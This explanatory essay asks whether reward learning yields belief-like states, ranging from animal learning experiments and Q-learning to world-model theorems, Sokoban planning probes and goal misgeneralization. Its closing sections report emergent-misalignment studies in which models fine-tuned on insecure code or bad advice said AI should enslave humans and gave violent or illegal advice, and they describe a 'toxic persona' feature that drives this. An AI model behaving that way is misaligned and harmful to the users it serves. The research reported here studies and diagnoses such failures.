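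In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend criteria they proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. They accept such an explanation only if experiments show that the action comes from a rational interaction between a belief about the action's result and a desire for that result. The action should therefore change both when the animal no longer wants the result and when the action no longer produces it.

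A severe test of whether an animal acts on a belief that its action brings food is to make the action prevent the food. Holland did this by withholding food from animals that approached the tray during a tone. An animal that approaches in order to get food should stop. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might have a sensible reason to continue. In one such experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl and still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which may have been enough to preserve a belief that approaching works.

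Heyes and Dickinson answer with the record of a pigeon over 40 trials. The bird had learned that a small visual stimulus came before food, and it pecked the stimulus. When the experimenters made pecking cancel the food, the pecking gradually died out. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice. Allen and Bekoff's suggestion doesn't fit this pattern, because the food that revived the pecking came on trials when the bird had not pecked. If the bird was pecking in order to get food, those trials should have taught it not to peck.

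This seems right about the pecking, but it doesn't show that the pigeon has no beliefs. The pigeon may well have represented that food was coming, and this may have made it peck without any thought of what pecking would achieve. Allen and Bekoff argue that beliefs can affect behaviour in such ways. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then tell a belief from an inner state that represents nothing to the animal. They worry that without a test that an animal can fail, we would end up using beliefs to explain how sunflowers turn to the light.

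Allen and Bekoff also complain that the criteria take too little account of an animal's natural life. Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution can make behaviour look rational in natural surroundings even if the animal isn't reasoning, so experimenters need unnatural situations to tell the difference. This is a good reason to use such situations, but an animal's failure in one may be misleading. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of the thirsty rats, which could seem to lack the relevant desire only because they had never had a chance to learn what sugar solution was like when they were thirsty.

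By these criteria, the dopamine experiment is better evidence that the rats stored information than that their actions were goal-directed. The rats went to the food cup less when the pellets became unpleasant. But nobody tested whether they went because they believed it would get them pellets, and Holland's result shows that animals will approach a food tray even when doing so loses them the food.

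### Can pigeons update a whole group at once?

The woman's beliefs about beer share a concept, so what she learns about one bottle can affect what she does with the rest. Pigeons can treat a new thing as a member of a familiar group if it looks like the other members. Urcuioli's *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* describes experiments in which pigeons learned to peck at photographs containing people and then pecked at new ones that also contained people. In another task, pigeons trained on one picture per category chose at chance when shown new pictures, but those trained on 12 per category chose accurately.

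*A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, by Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, describes a 1988 experiment by William Vaughan. He divided 40 slides of trees into two arbitrary sets, so pigeons could not sort them by appearance. The pigeons got food for responding to slides in one set but not the other. Once they had learned this, Vaughan reversed the sets, so that the previously unrewarded slides now brought food. He repeated the reversal many times. Eventually the birds needed to see only a few slides after a reversal before they changed their responses to the rest.

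A pigeon could not have done this by learning about each slide separately after every reversal, and no shared look distinguished one set of slides from the other. But reward had already trained both responses to every slide. The bird might have learned one list of responses for days when the first set was rewarded and another for days when the second set was. It could then use a few unexpected outcomes at the start of a session to choose between the lists. That would still be impressive, but the behaviour would be less new than it appears.

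Jitsumori and colleagues therefore looked for connections they had not trained. They used small lights to show two sets of four patterns, labelled A, B, C and D in each set. Four pigeons learned through repeated reversals that A and B changed value together, as did C and D. One bird needed 17 reversals to learn the first pairing and nine to learn the second. The experimenters then trained the birds with A changing value with C, and B with D. They never trained the relation between A and D or between B and C.

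To test the relation between A and D, the experimenters changed the value of the A patterns and inserted some choices between the D patterns, with no food for either choice. They did this in two sessions, with opposite values. A bird that went by what the D patterns had last signalled would be right in one session and wrong in the other, averaging about 50 per cent. A bird that applied the change in A to D would be right in both. Two of the four pigeons showed one of the two untrained relations. So a pigeon can sometimes extend a group beyond the pairs it learned, but this result from four birds is weak evidence for a general ability.

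Psychologists also disagree about what counts as treating things as equivalent. On Murray Sidman's stricter definition, an animal that has learned to match A to B and B to C must also match B to A and A to C without being trained to. Steven Hayes disputed whether Vaughan's pigeons had shown equivalence, and Vaughan responded in *Reply to Hayes* (1989). According to Jitsumori and colleagues, people with language usually pass Sidman's tests, while the evidence from pigeons, monkeys and chimpanzees is weak. A sea lion has done better on these tests than those other animals.

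Pigeons do better still when the members of a group predict the same result. In a method that Urcuioli describes, a pigeon gets food for choosing vertical stripes after seeing red, but only a lit, empty food tray for correctly choosing horizontal stripes after seeing green. It then learns separately that a circle comes before food and a dot before the lit, empty tray. When the circle then replaces red, a bird that treats the two as equivalent should choose vertical stripes, even though it has never been rewarded for that choice after a circle. Pigeons do come to treat such stimuli as equivalent.

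The birds might do this through a kind of inner chaining. During the first task, expecting food becomes a cue for choosing vertical stripes. Later, the circle also makes the bird expect food, and that expectation triggers the same choice. This would explain the behaviour without a concept that covers both red and circles. But the expectation would still function partly like a concept, because whatever the bird learned to do when expecting food could now apply to anything that predicts food.

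Stimuli that share a response don't always form such a group. In one experiment, pigeons learned to sort 48 stimuli and then learned new responses to four of them. Their choices for the other 44 fitted the old training better than the new. The woman would do something similar if she learned that one brand of beer had been recalled and sensibly kept drinking the others. A useful concept lets a learner apply some discoveries to the whole group and others to a single member, so it isn't enough for an animal to apply every change to the whole group.

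### Does it matter what the animal's states represent?

These results bear directly on how a learned state produces suitable untrained behaviour. Rats store links that no reward has obviously strengthened, and they can use what they have learned about an action when its result loses value. Outcome devaluation is the best evidence that such information can combine with a desire to guide action. But the experiments involve only one or two links at a time, and usually a choice among a few familiar actions. Hiding a fridge key depends on beliefs about keys, drawers, a housemate and Saturday, and none of these experiments explains how a learner combines so many beliefs.

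The explanatory question, whether what a state represents helps to explain the behaviour, is harder to answer. Colwill and Rescorla's experiment resembles the earlier test in which the woman's state had indicated milk instead of beer. Their rats' training with the lever and the chain was similar except for the food each action brought, and that difference determined which action a rat gave up. It is natural to say that the rat stopped pressing the lever because it represented pressing as the way to get the sugar solution.

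Hofmann and Schulte could describe the same events without appealing to representation. They could say that pressing and sugar occurred together, that a physical connection formed between the states these produced in the rat, and that illness later changed the effect of one of those states. The rat would press less whether or not we call the connection a representation.

The artificial dopamine bursts make their description more tempting. A burst at the start of X would ordinarily indicate that something unexpected had happened. In the trials with C, the rat could already predict X from A, so X was no surprise. An experimenter caused the burst by switching on a light, and the rat learned anyway, so the learning depended on the burst itself. Similarly, an electrode could have made the sea slug's neuron fire without any touch.

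Dretske could reply that dopamine bursts have this role in learning because they normally indicate surprising events. He could add that the link the rats learned was accurate, since X did follow C. But an experimenter who changes what an animal's state indicates will usually also change which events occur together in its training. If the animal then behaves differently, both sides can explain why. Hofmann and Schulte imagined two rats whose states indicated different things although the same events occurred in their training. Those rats would behave in exactly the same way.

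## How can training by reward produce one representation that serves many actions?

A programmer who trains an artificial agent can see exactly which links a reward strengthens, whereas psychologists have to infer what a rat has learned from what it does. In the simplest programs, reward strengthens one link at a time, much as Thorndike supposed.

### A separate entry for each action

Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each action, the program changes one entry:

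new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation the action led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′ across the available actions a′. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The part in square brackets is the difference between reward received and reward expected, as in Pober's account of desire, except that "received" now includes an estimate of future reward.

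Suppose a simulated rat starts with zeros everywhere, food is worth 1, each trial ends when food arrives, and α is 0.1. The first press in the light raises the entry for pressing from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. After ten presses the table looks like this:

| Situation | Press bar | Pull chain | Groom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Light off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten thousand more presses would bring the first entry very close to 1 and leave the other five at zero. The program would have learned nothing about pulling the chain, because it had never pulled it.

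Q-learning can pass value back along a sequence of actions. If the rat pulls the chain in the dark and the light comes on, no food arrives, but the highest entry in the new row is 0.65. With a discount of 0.9, the entry for pulling the chain in the dark rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.06. Trainers use the same method, called chaining, with real rats. Chaining, too, works only for actions the program has tried.

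The table also fails to reproduce Adams and Dickinson's result, in which rats pressed less for a food that had become unpleasant. The entry of 0.65 records how well pressing has turned out but not that pressing brings food. If the food goes bad, the entry doesn't change until the program presses again and gets something worse.

### Two actions that share a feature

For complicated tasks, programmers usually replace the table with a neural network, which computes the action values from a description of the situation. On the way, the network computes features, which are intermediate numbers that several outputs can use. The smallest useful example has one input, one feature and two actions:

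feature = w × input
value of action 1 = v₁ × feature
value of action 2 = v₂ × feature

Let the input be 1, the feature weight w be 0.5, and the action weights v₁ and v₂ be 1 and −0.5. The feature is then 0.5, and the two actions have values of 0.5 and −0.25. The agent takes action 1, and the outcome gives a target of 1.5 for that action's value, so the error is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The program now takes one gradient step, which means that it nudges each weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, and using the old weights for both calculations, the changes are:

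change in v₁ = 0.1 × error × feature = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05
change in w = 0.1 × error × v₁ × input = 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1

The weight v₂ stays at −0.5 because it has no effect on the value of action 1. But the feature is now 0.6, so action 1's value rises to 1.05 × 0.6 = 0.63 and action 2's value falls to −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30. A reward for action 1 has changed how the agent values action 2, which it has never tried.

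The objection to Dretske was that reward explains only the links it trained. In this network, training one link alters others, so the objection needs at least some qualification. However, the change is not necessarily an improvement. The value of action 2 changed by v₂ × 0.1, so it would have risen if v₂ had been positive and stayed the same if v₂ had been zero. In a new network the programmer usually sets the weights at random, so the direction of the change depends on chance. If action 2 closes the food hatch, the lower value is appropriate. If action 2 is another way of getting food, the network's estimate of its value has become slightly less accurate. Repeating the step until action 1 reaches its target would lower action 2's value to about −0.54 without any trials of action 2.

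Earlier training can make the change more suitable. Suppose the program has worked in many boxes where pulling a chain brought half as much food as pressing a bar, and this has set the weights for pressing and pulling at 1 and 0.5. In a new box with a new light, it only presses the bar. If the feature again starts at 0.5 and the target for pressing is 1.5, the value of pulling rises from 0.25 to about 0.54 as the program learns the value of pressing. If pulling still brings half as much food, the correct value is 0.75. The value of pulling falls short because some of the learning changes the weight for pressing instead of the shared feature.

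This partly answers Ludwig's puzzle about how the taste of beer could prepare a belief for all its roles, since earlier rewards can set the weights so that the next reward has sensible effects elsewhere. But the program in the new box had already earned food by pulling chains. Hiding a key to protect beer requires more than adjusting an action's value by a familiar proportion.

Dretske could also use this example. Suppose the input were unrelated to reward, and the target for action 1 was 1.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The errors would be +1 and −1, the steps would roughly cancel, and the feature would stay near 0.5. So the fact that the input indicated a rewarding situation helps explain why the feature grew, and therefore why the value of action 2 changed. What a state indicated in training can help explain a link that reward never directly strengthened. Hofmann and Schulte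 would presumably answer that the arithmetic depends only on which inputs and rewards occurred together, as they say about the rat.

Sharing can also lose information that a later task will need. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes an environment in which moving right is the best action everywhere. A representation used only to maximise reward there can be the same for every location. One that predicts future reward has to distinguish the columns, since some are nearer the reward. If the agent later faces a task in which the best action varies from place to place, the first representation is useless. So reward for one kind of action may produce a feature that is useful for little else.

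### Learning what actions lead to

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model-based agent usually chooses what to do. The agent has a model of what leads to what, which it uses to generate possible sequences of future events, called rollouts, from its present situation. It estimates the value of each available action from these rollouts and takes the best one.

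The woman's decision about the fridge key can illustrate this with some invented numbers. She thinks the beer has a 0.3 chance of lasting until Saturday if she leaves the key in the lock, and a 0.9 chance if she hides it. Beer on Saturday is worth 10 to her, and hiding the key costs her 1 in trouble:

value of hiding the key = 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
value of leaving it = 0.3 × 10 = 3

So she hides the key. If she learns that her housemate is away until Sunday, the beer has a 0.9 chance of lasting whether or not she hides the key, so leaving it is better by 9 to 8. If she has given up drinking, so that Saturday's beer is worth nothing to her, leaving the key is better by 0 to −1. Changing one belief or desire is enough to change what she does, without any reward for hiding keys. The combining agent in the earlier count of links needed so many fewer entries because it worked this way.

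Reward seems to do little to build such a model, since the rats learned the maze without being fed there. It mainly determines which outcomes are worth having. If people learn this way, Dretske's rewarded link isn't the basic unit from which belief develops, although reward may still affect what an agent pays attention to and where it goes.

Prediction alone isn't always enough, however. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting what tends to accompany an action from predicting what would happen if the agent chose it. A program trained on observations of a man who carries an umbrella only when rain is forecast would learn that rain often follows when he carries it. If the program used that prediction to plan, it might leave the umbrella at home to prevent rain. An agent that tries actions itself has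 a better chance of learning what they cause.

Planning also requires some actions to compare. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten actions. Khetarpal and colleagues reduce the search by using affordances, which are actions that would have their intended result in the current situation. A robot hand beside a block can pick it up, but the same movement from across the room would miss it. They gave a simulated robot arm a perfect model of a task in which it had to stack three blocks. The arm did well with an accurate list of affordances, but despite the perfect model, it failed badly when the list was wrong and it had little time to search.

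This affects the beer case too. The woman may know what would happen if she hid the key, but she also knows what would happen if she did many other things, such as painting the fridge. She has to think of hiding the key before her knowledge of its consequences can help. A model can more easily explain how she evaluates a new action than how she came to think of it.

### Storing where a path leads

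An agent can get some of the flexibility of a model without planning step by step. The successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each situation in the future, with later visits counting for less. In the notation of *Successor Feature Representations* (2021), simplified to leave out the first action, the entry for situation s′ in the row for situation s is:

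M(s, s′) = sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵏ × P(agent is in s′ after k steps, starting from s)

Suppose an agent always walks from A to B to C and stops there, and the discount γ is 0.9. Starting from A, the agent reaches B after one step and C after two, so A's row is 1, 0.9, 0.81. To get the value of A, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward in that place and adds the results. A reward of 10 at C gives A a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If someone moves the reward to B, the value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent has to learn where the reward is now, but it doesn't have to relearn the path. A table of values would store only 8.1, which would be wrong until the agent walked the path again and corrected it.

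The agent can learn these rows one step at a time. In *SR-Reward* (2025), a situation's row is one visit to itself plus the discounted row of the next situation. B's row is 0, 1, 0.9. Multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0, 0.9, 0.81, and adding one visit to A gives A's row, which is 1, 0.9, 0.81. The method resembles the one for learning action values, but *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) notes that it learns from errors in predicting situations. A rat could therefore learn rows like these in a maze without food and use them after its first meal there, which would account for much of what Tolman and Honzik saw.

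*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea from particular places to features of situations. The agent learns how much of each feature an action will lead to, and separately how much each feature is worth. Suppose that going to the kitchen leads to 0.9 units of beer and no company, while phoning friends leads to 0.5 units of beer and 1 of company. For someone who values beer at 10 and company at 0, going to the kitchen is worth 9 and phoning friends is worth 5. For someone who values beer at 4 and company at 6, going to the kitchen is worth 3.6 and phoning friends is worth 8. The expectations about beer and company are the same in both cases. These expectations function partly like beliefs, and the values placed on the features function partly like desires.

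The division is neat partly because it relies on the reward being a weighted sum of the features, which *Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies as a limitation. A woman who wants beer on Saturday only if her friends come doesn't value beer and company separately. To represent this preference, the agent would need another feature for having both at once.

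A more serious limit is that the successor representation describes where the agent goes under its present policy. Suppose A also has a turning to D that the agent never takes. A's entry for D is then 0, so even a reward of 100 at D adds nothing to the value of A. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) notes that when a reward moves to places the agent rarely visited, the agent has to relearn the representation from scratch. According to *Successor Feature Sets* (2021), programmers typically keep a limited list of policies and share information among them. That helps if one of the listed policies goes to D.

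A successor representation mostly lets an agent re-evaluate routes it already takes. The woman needs more than this, since she has never followed a policy that involved hiding a fridge key. A planner with a model can put together steps it has never taken in that order.

### Policies that take a goal

A programmer can also train a goal-conditioned policy, which selects actions based on both the agent's situation and a goal the programmer supplies. With the same view of a corridor, the agent might turn left if its goal is the kitchen and right if its goal is the front door. The goal input plays the part of a desire. During training, the programmer sets many goals and rewards the agent whenever it achieves the current one. Features that are useful for several goals then get training from all of them.

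Giving a policy the goal as an extra input guarantees little by itself. A table with a separate row for every combination of situation and goal is also a goal-conditioned policy, and reward could fill it in one entry at a time. Such a table would be blank for any goal the agent had never pursued. The more interesting question is what an agent must have learned to do well at goals it never trained on.

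Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the uses of the term "world model". Richens and colleagues use it more precisely, to mean a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, with a limit on how wrong the estimates can be.

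They assume an environment with a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The agent can get from any situation to any other, the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time, and the agent can observe its situation fully. The simplest goal is a condition to be met now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also combine subgoals in a sequence, as when a robot has to clean the kitchen and then return to its charger, or offer alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

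The agent follows a fixed rule without any randomness, and its competence depends on a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, then this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues show that one can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than:

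|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The limit is about the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if its competence extends to depth 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment if it can keep to that failure rate over very long sequences.

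### How the proof works

In the proof, we find out what an agent has learned by offering it bets. Suppose that pulling a certain chain opens a door with probability p. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then open the door at most r times in ten pulls, or press a green button and then open the door more than r times in ten pulls. Its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

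When r is 0, green is usually the better choice, since the door only has to open once. When r is 10, red can't fail. As r increases, a competent agent switches from green to red, and we can estimate p from where it switches. If p is 0.7, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the best agent switches when r reaches 7. A switch at 7 means that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be about a tenth as wide. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise but still usable.

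For each probability, the proof needs only about n of these either-or goals. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain how training on simple tasks produces broad abilities. To do well at the simple tasks, an agent has to learn enough about its environment to handle any other goal in principle. In practice, the agent might have that information but be unable to use it for anything else.

They also prove a theorem about agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of an action. Such an agent can always choose the best action even if nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. If pressing a bar is the action most likely to bring food at the next step, the best choice is to press, whether the chance of food is 0.9 or 0.4. A competent agent must have a model only when its goals involve several steps. Dretske's rat has a one-step goal, so the theorem gives no reason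 to think it needed a model to press the bar.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions, using agents that had learned from records of random wandering. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption. Even so, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is good evidence that the method tolerates uneven competence, but it doesn't show that training by reward produces the competence, because these agents didn't learn from reward.

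### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table that listed the right first button for every bet would satisfy the theorem. One could calculate p by finding where the table's entries change from green to red, but no single entry would represent p, and no entry would help with more than one goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, saying that it does not address how, or whether, the model "is represented inside the agent".

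No brain or computer could store a table of this sort, with a separate answer for every goal. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). A real agent with such wide competence therefore almost certainly reuses what it has learned. But this argument depends on storage limits, which play no part in the theorem, and it doesn't establish what form the reusable information takes.

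The method also requires us to know the agent's goal. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces a policy, whereas this method takes a policy and a goal and produces a model. *Math for AI safety* says that we can't recover both the agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone without further assumptions. The woman might hide the key because she wants to keep her beer and thinks her housemate will take it, or because she wants to annoy him and thinks he will waste an hour looking for it.

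The theorem also differs from belief in that it concerns the true probabilities, whereas a belief can be false. Richens and colleagues offer a variation that allows for error. If we assume that the agent acts well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model even where it is mistaken. However, this variation assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

An agent can have a model of what its actions lead to without knowing every cause in the environment. Suppose a light and a humming noise in the rat's box always start together. An agent could pursue any goal in the box without knowing whether the light's circuit causes the hum or the other way round. If someone cut a wire, though, it would need to know. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem covers agents that cope with such interference. The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains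 the intuition that an agent that can keep control of an outcome through all sorts of disturbances must have learned what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on back. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### What later work changed

The assumption that the agent is equally reliable at every goal soon drew criticism. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that decides from its present situation alone will exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem still holds, since it applies to goals up to a chosen depth, but this result means that few realistic agents will satisfy the assumption at the large depths where the theorem would be most informative.

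Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time, such as a key opening a door. If the agent does well at bets on that step, they can guarantee that its behaviour encodes an accurate estimate for it, even if the agent gets other steps wrong. In a maze of 625 squares, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed this test, and a pen and some paper where it had failed. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door, but it often got stuck in loops on its way to write on the paper.

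Their agents already contained explicit models and planned with them, so the maze shows that the test can locate the reliable parts of a model, but not that reward produces one. The experimenter must also know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, before running the test. Khetarpal and colleagues likewise prove that an agent competent at a limited set of aims must have a partial model, covering the actions that serve those aims. People are more like this agent. The woman can predict what her housemate will do about a locked fridge, but she may not know what the compressor will do if she tips the fridge on its side.

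Cifuentes removed two other assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that act partly at random and agents that can't fully observe their situation. He also showed that goals offering only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals. But he points out that when situations are hidden, an agent that can't tell one situation from another can still do as well as possible on the bets by choosing the right first button and then moving at random until it has completed the required trials. It may even achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true situation, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world.

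Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal with a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible success rate, averaged across a set of bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. An agent whose success rate is 10 per cent below the best possible can choose the worse side at most 15 per cent of the time, because 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675, which is 90 per cent of 0.75. An agent that does this well on bets with clear favourites must make choices that reflect which side is the favourite, even if it sometimes chooses at random.

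Nayebi applies the same reasoning to memory, which is where the mathematics comes closest to belief. A closed fridge looks the same whether there is beer or milk inside. An agent that does well at bets on the contents must be in a different memory state after reading a note about beer than after reading one about milk. Otherwise it would bet the same way in both cases and do badly in at least one. So doing well can require an internal difference that corresponds to something the agent can't currently see.

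The agent only has to represent the distinctions that the bets test. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that are "never tested by the goals". Nayebi also proves that tasks that fall into separate blocks favour a memory with separate parts. If an agent fetched drinks and guarded them in separate tasks, it might therefore hold two records of the beer, one for each purpose, and an update to one might not change the other. Tasks that required fetching and guarding together would put more pressure on the agent to connect the two records.

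## Does learning in trained AI systems carry over to behaviour that was never rewarded?

The theorems about capable agents show what an agent's choices must reflect, but little about how the agent makes them. In a trained neural network, researchers can search for an internal state that carries information about, say, a future move, then alter that state and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

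### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so playing well seems to require looking ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that learned to play on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, without giving it a model of the game or a planning method.

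The researchers supposed that a network that planned would represent two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). They looked for these with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activity. Each probe received the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for a single square, and it had only 160 weights, too few to learn much Sokoban. Comparison probes trained on the board itself did far worse, so the network had apparently computed something about its future moves that a simple probe can't read off the board.

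A network may hold information that it never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally chose, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long route, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

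| Layer altered | Player's route, learned pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, so some probably worked quite often. But the learned patterns did better on average in every layer, and their results varied little.

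The network also seems to improve its plans before acting on them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the plans that the probes read from it predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time these representations formed. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent planning on unfamiliar boards, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared.

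In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban network trained in a similar way and found connections that encode how each action changes a position. These connections amount to part of a model of the game, and the network uses them to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another route develop.

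So training by reward, without any human text or examples to imitate, can produce reusable knowledge of what actions lead to, which is more than Dretske's recruitment seemed able to provide. But the designers helped by making the network convolutional. It applies the same connection weights at every square, so anything it learns about pushing a box in one corner is available in all the others. The network has also only ever had one goal, and nobody tested whether it could use its knowledge of pushing for another, such as keeping a box away from a target.

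### When the reward fits two goals

Older experiments with a video game show that an AI system's skills can carry over to new situations while serving the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put the coin in a random place, the agent often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

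This is the same problem as Stich's light and food. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level went together throughout training, so reward could not favour one goal over the other. With a trained agent, though, an experimenter can move the coin to find out which goal the agent learned. The experimenters also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some levels, and the mistake became rarer as the share of those levels increased. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training. The agents still learned to go to coins anywhere in the level.

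Unrewarded experience may help too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned from ordinary levels with reward, then kept learning from levels where the coin had been moved and it got no information about reward. It learned to pursue the coin.

### How far does bad advice spread?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Its developers then train it further, partly by reward, to behave like a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is any later training on a narrower set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, without reward.

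*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised experiment first made public in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code on more than 80 per cent of similar requests. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and to give violent or illegal advice in response to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against the developers' intentions.

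The eight questions favoured a high rate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate was only 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The model also gave more malicious answers when the researchers asked it to write them as Python code, which made the test look more like the training.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't become malicious. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. So practice in writing flawed code doesn't by itself explain the spread. Betley and colleagues suggest that the spread depends on the apparent intention behind the answers.

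Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI obtained similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with supervised training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then repeated the experiment with reward. A second model scored answers from o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, and gave inaccurate answers high scores. As training went on, o3-mini became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger in a version without the usual safety training. Models rewarded for bad advice also mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning much more often than models rewarded for good advice.

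This experiment resembles the rat's training more than Betley's experiment does, because each reward was only a number. The training rewarded o3-mini for malicious answers only on the subject it was training on, but the model also gave malicious answers more often on other subjects.

### A feature with many effects

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the spread inside versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested what each one did.

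One notable feature was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Artificially increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without any fine-tuning, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several other features were related to sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice made one of these more active than training on subtly wrong advice did, and it also produced more absurd or satirical answers. How the training affected other behaviour therefore depended somewhat on the training data, and the features partly predict these differences.

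A later replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found misalignment rates of about 17 to 35 per cent across several models and subjects. In all the models, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal and empathy became less active. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment.

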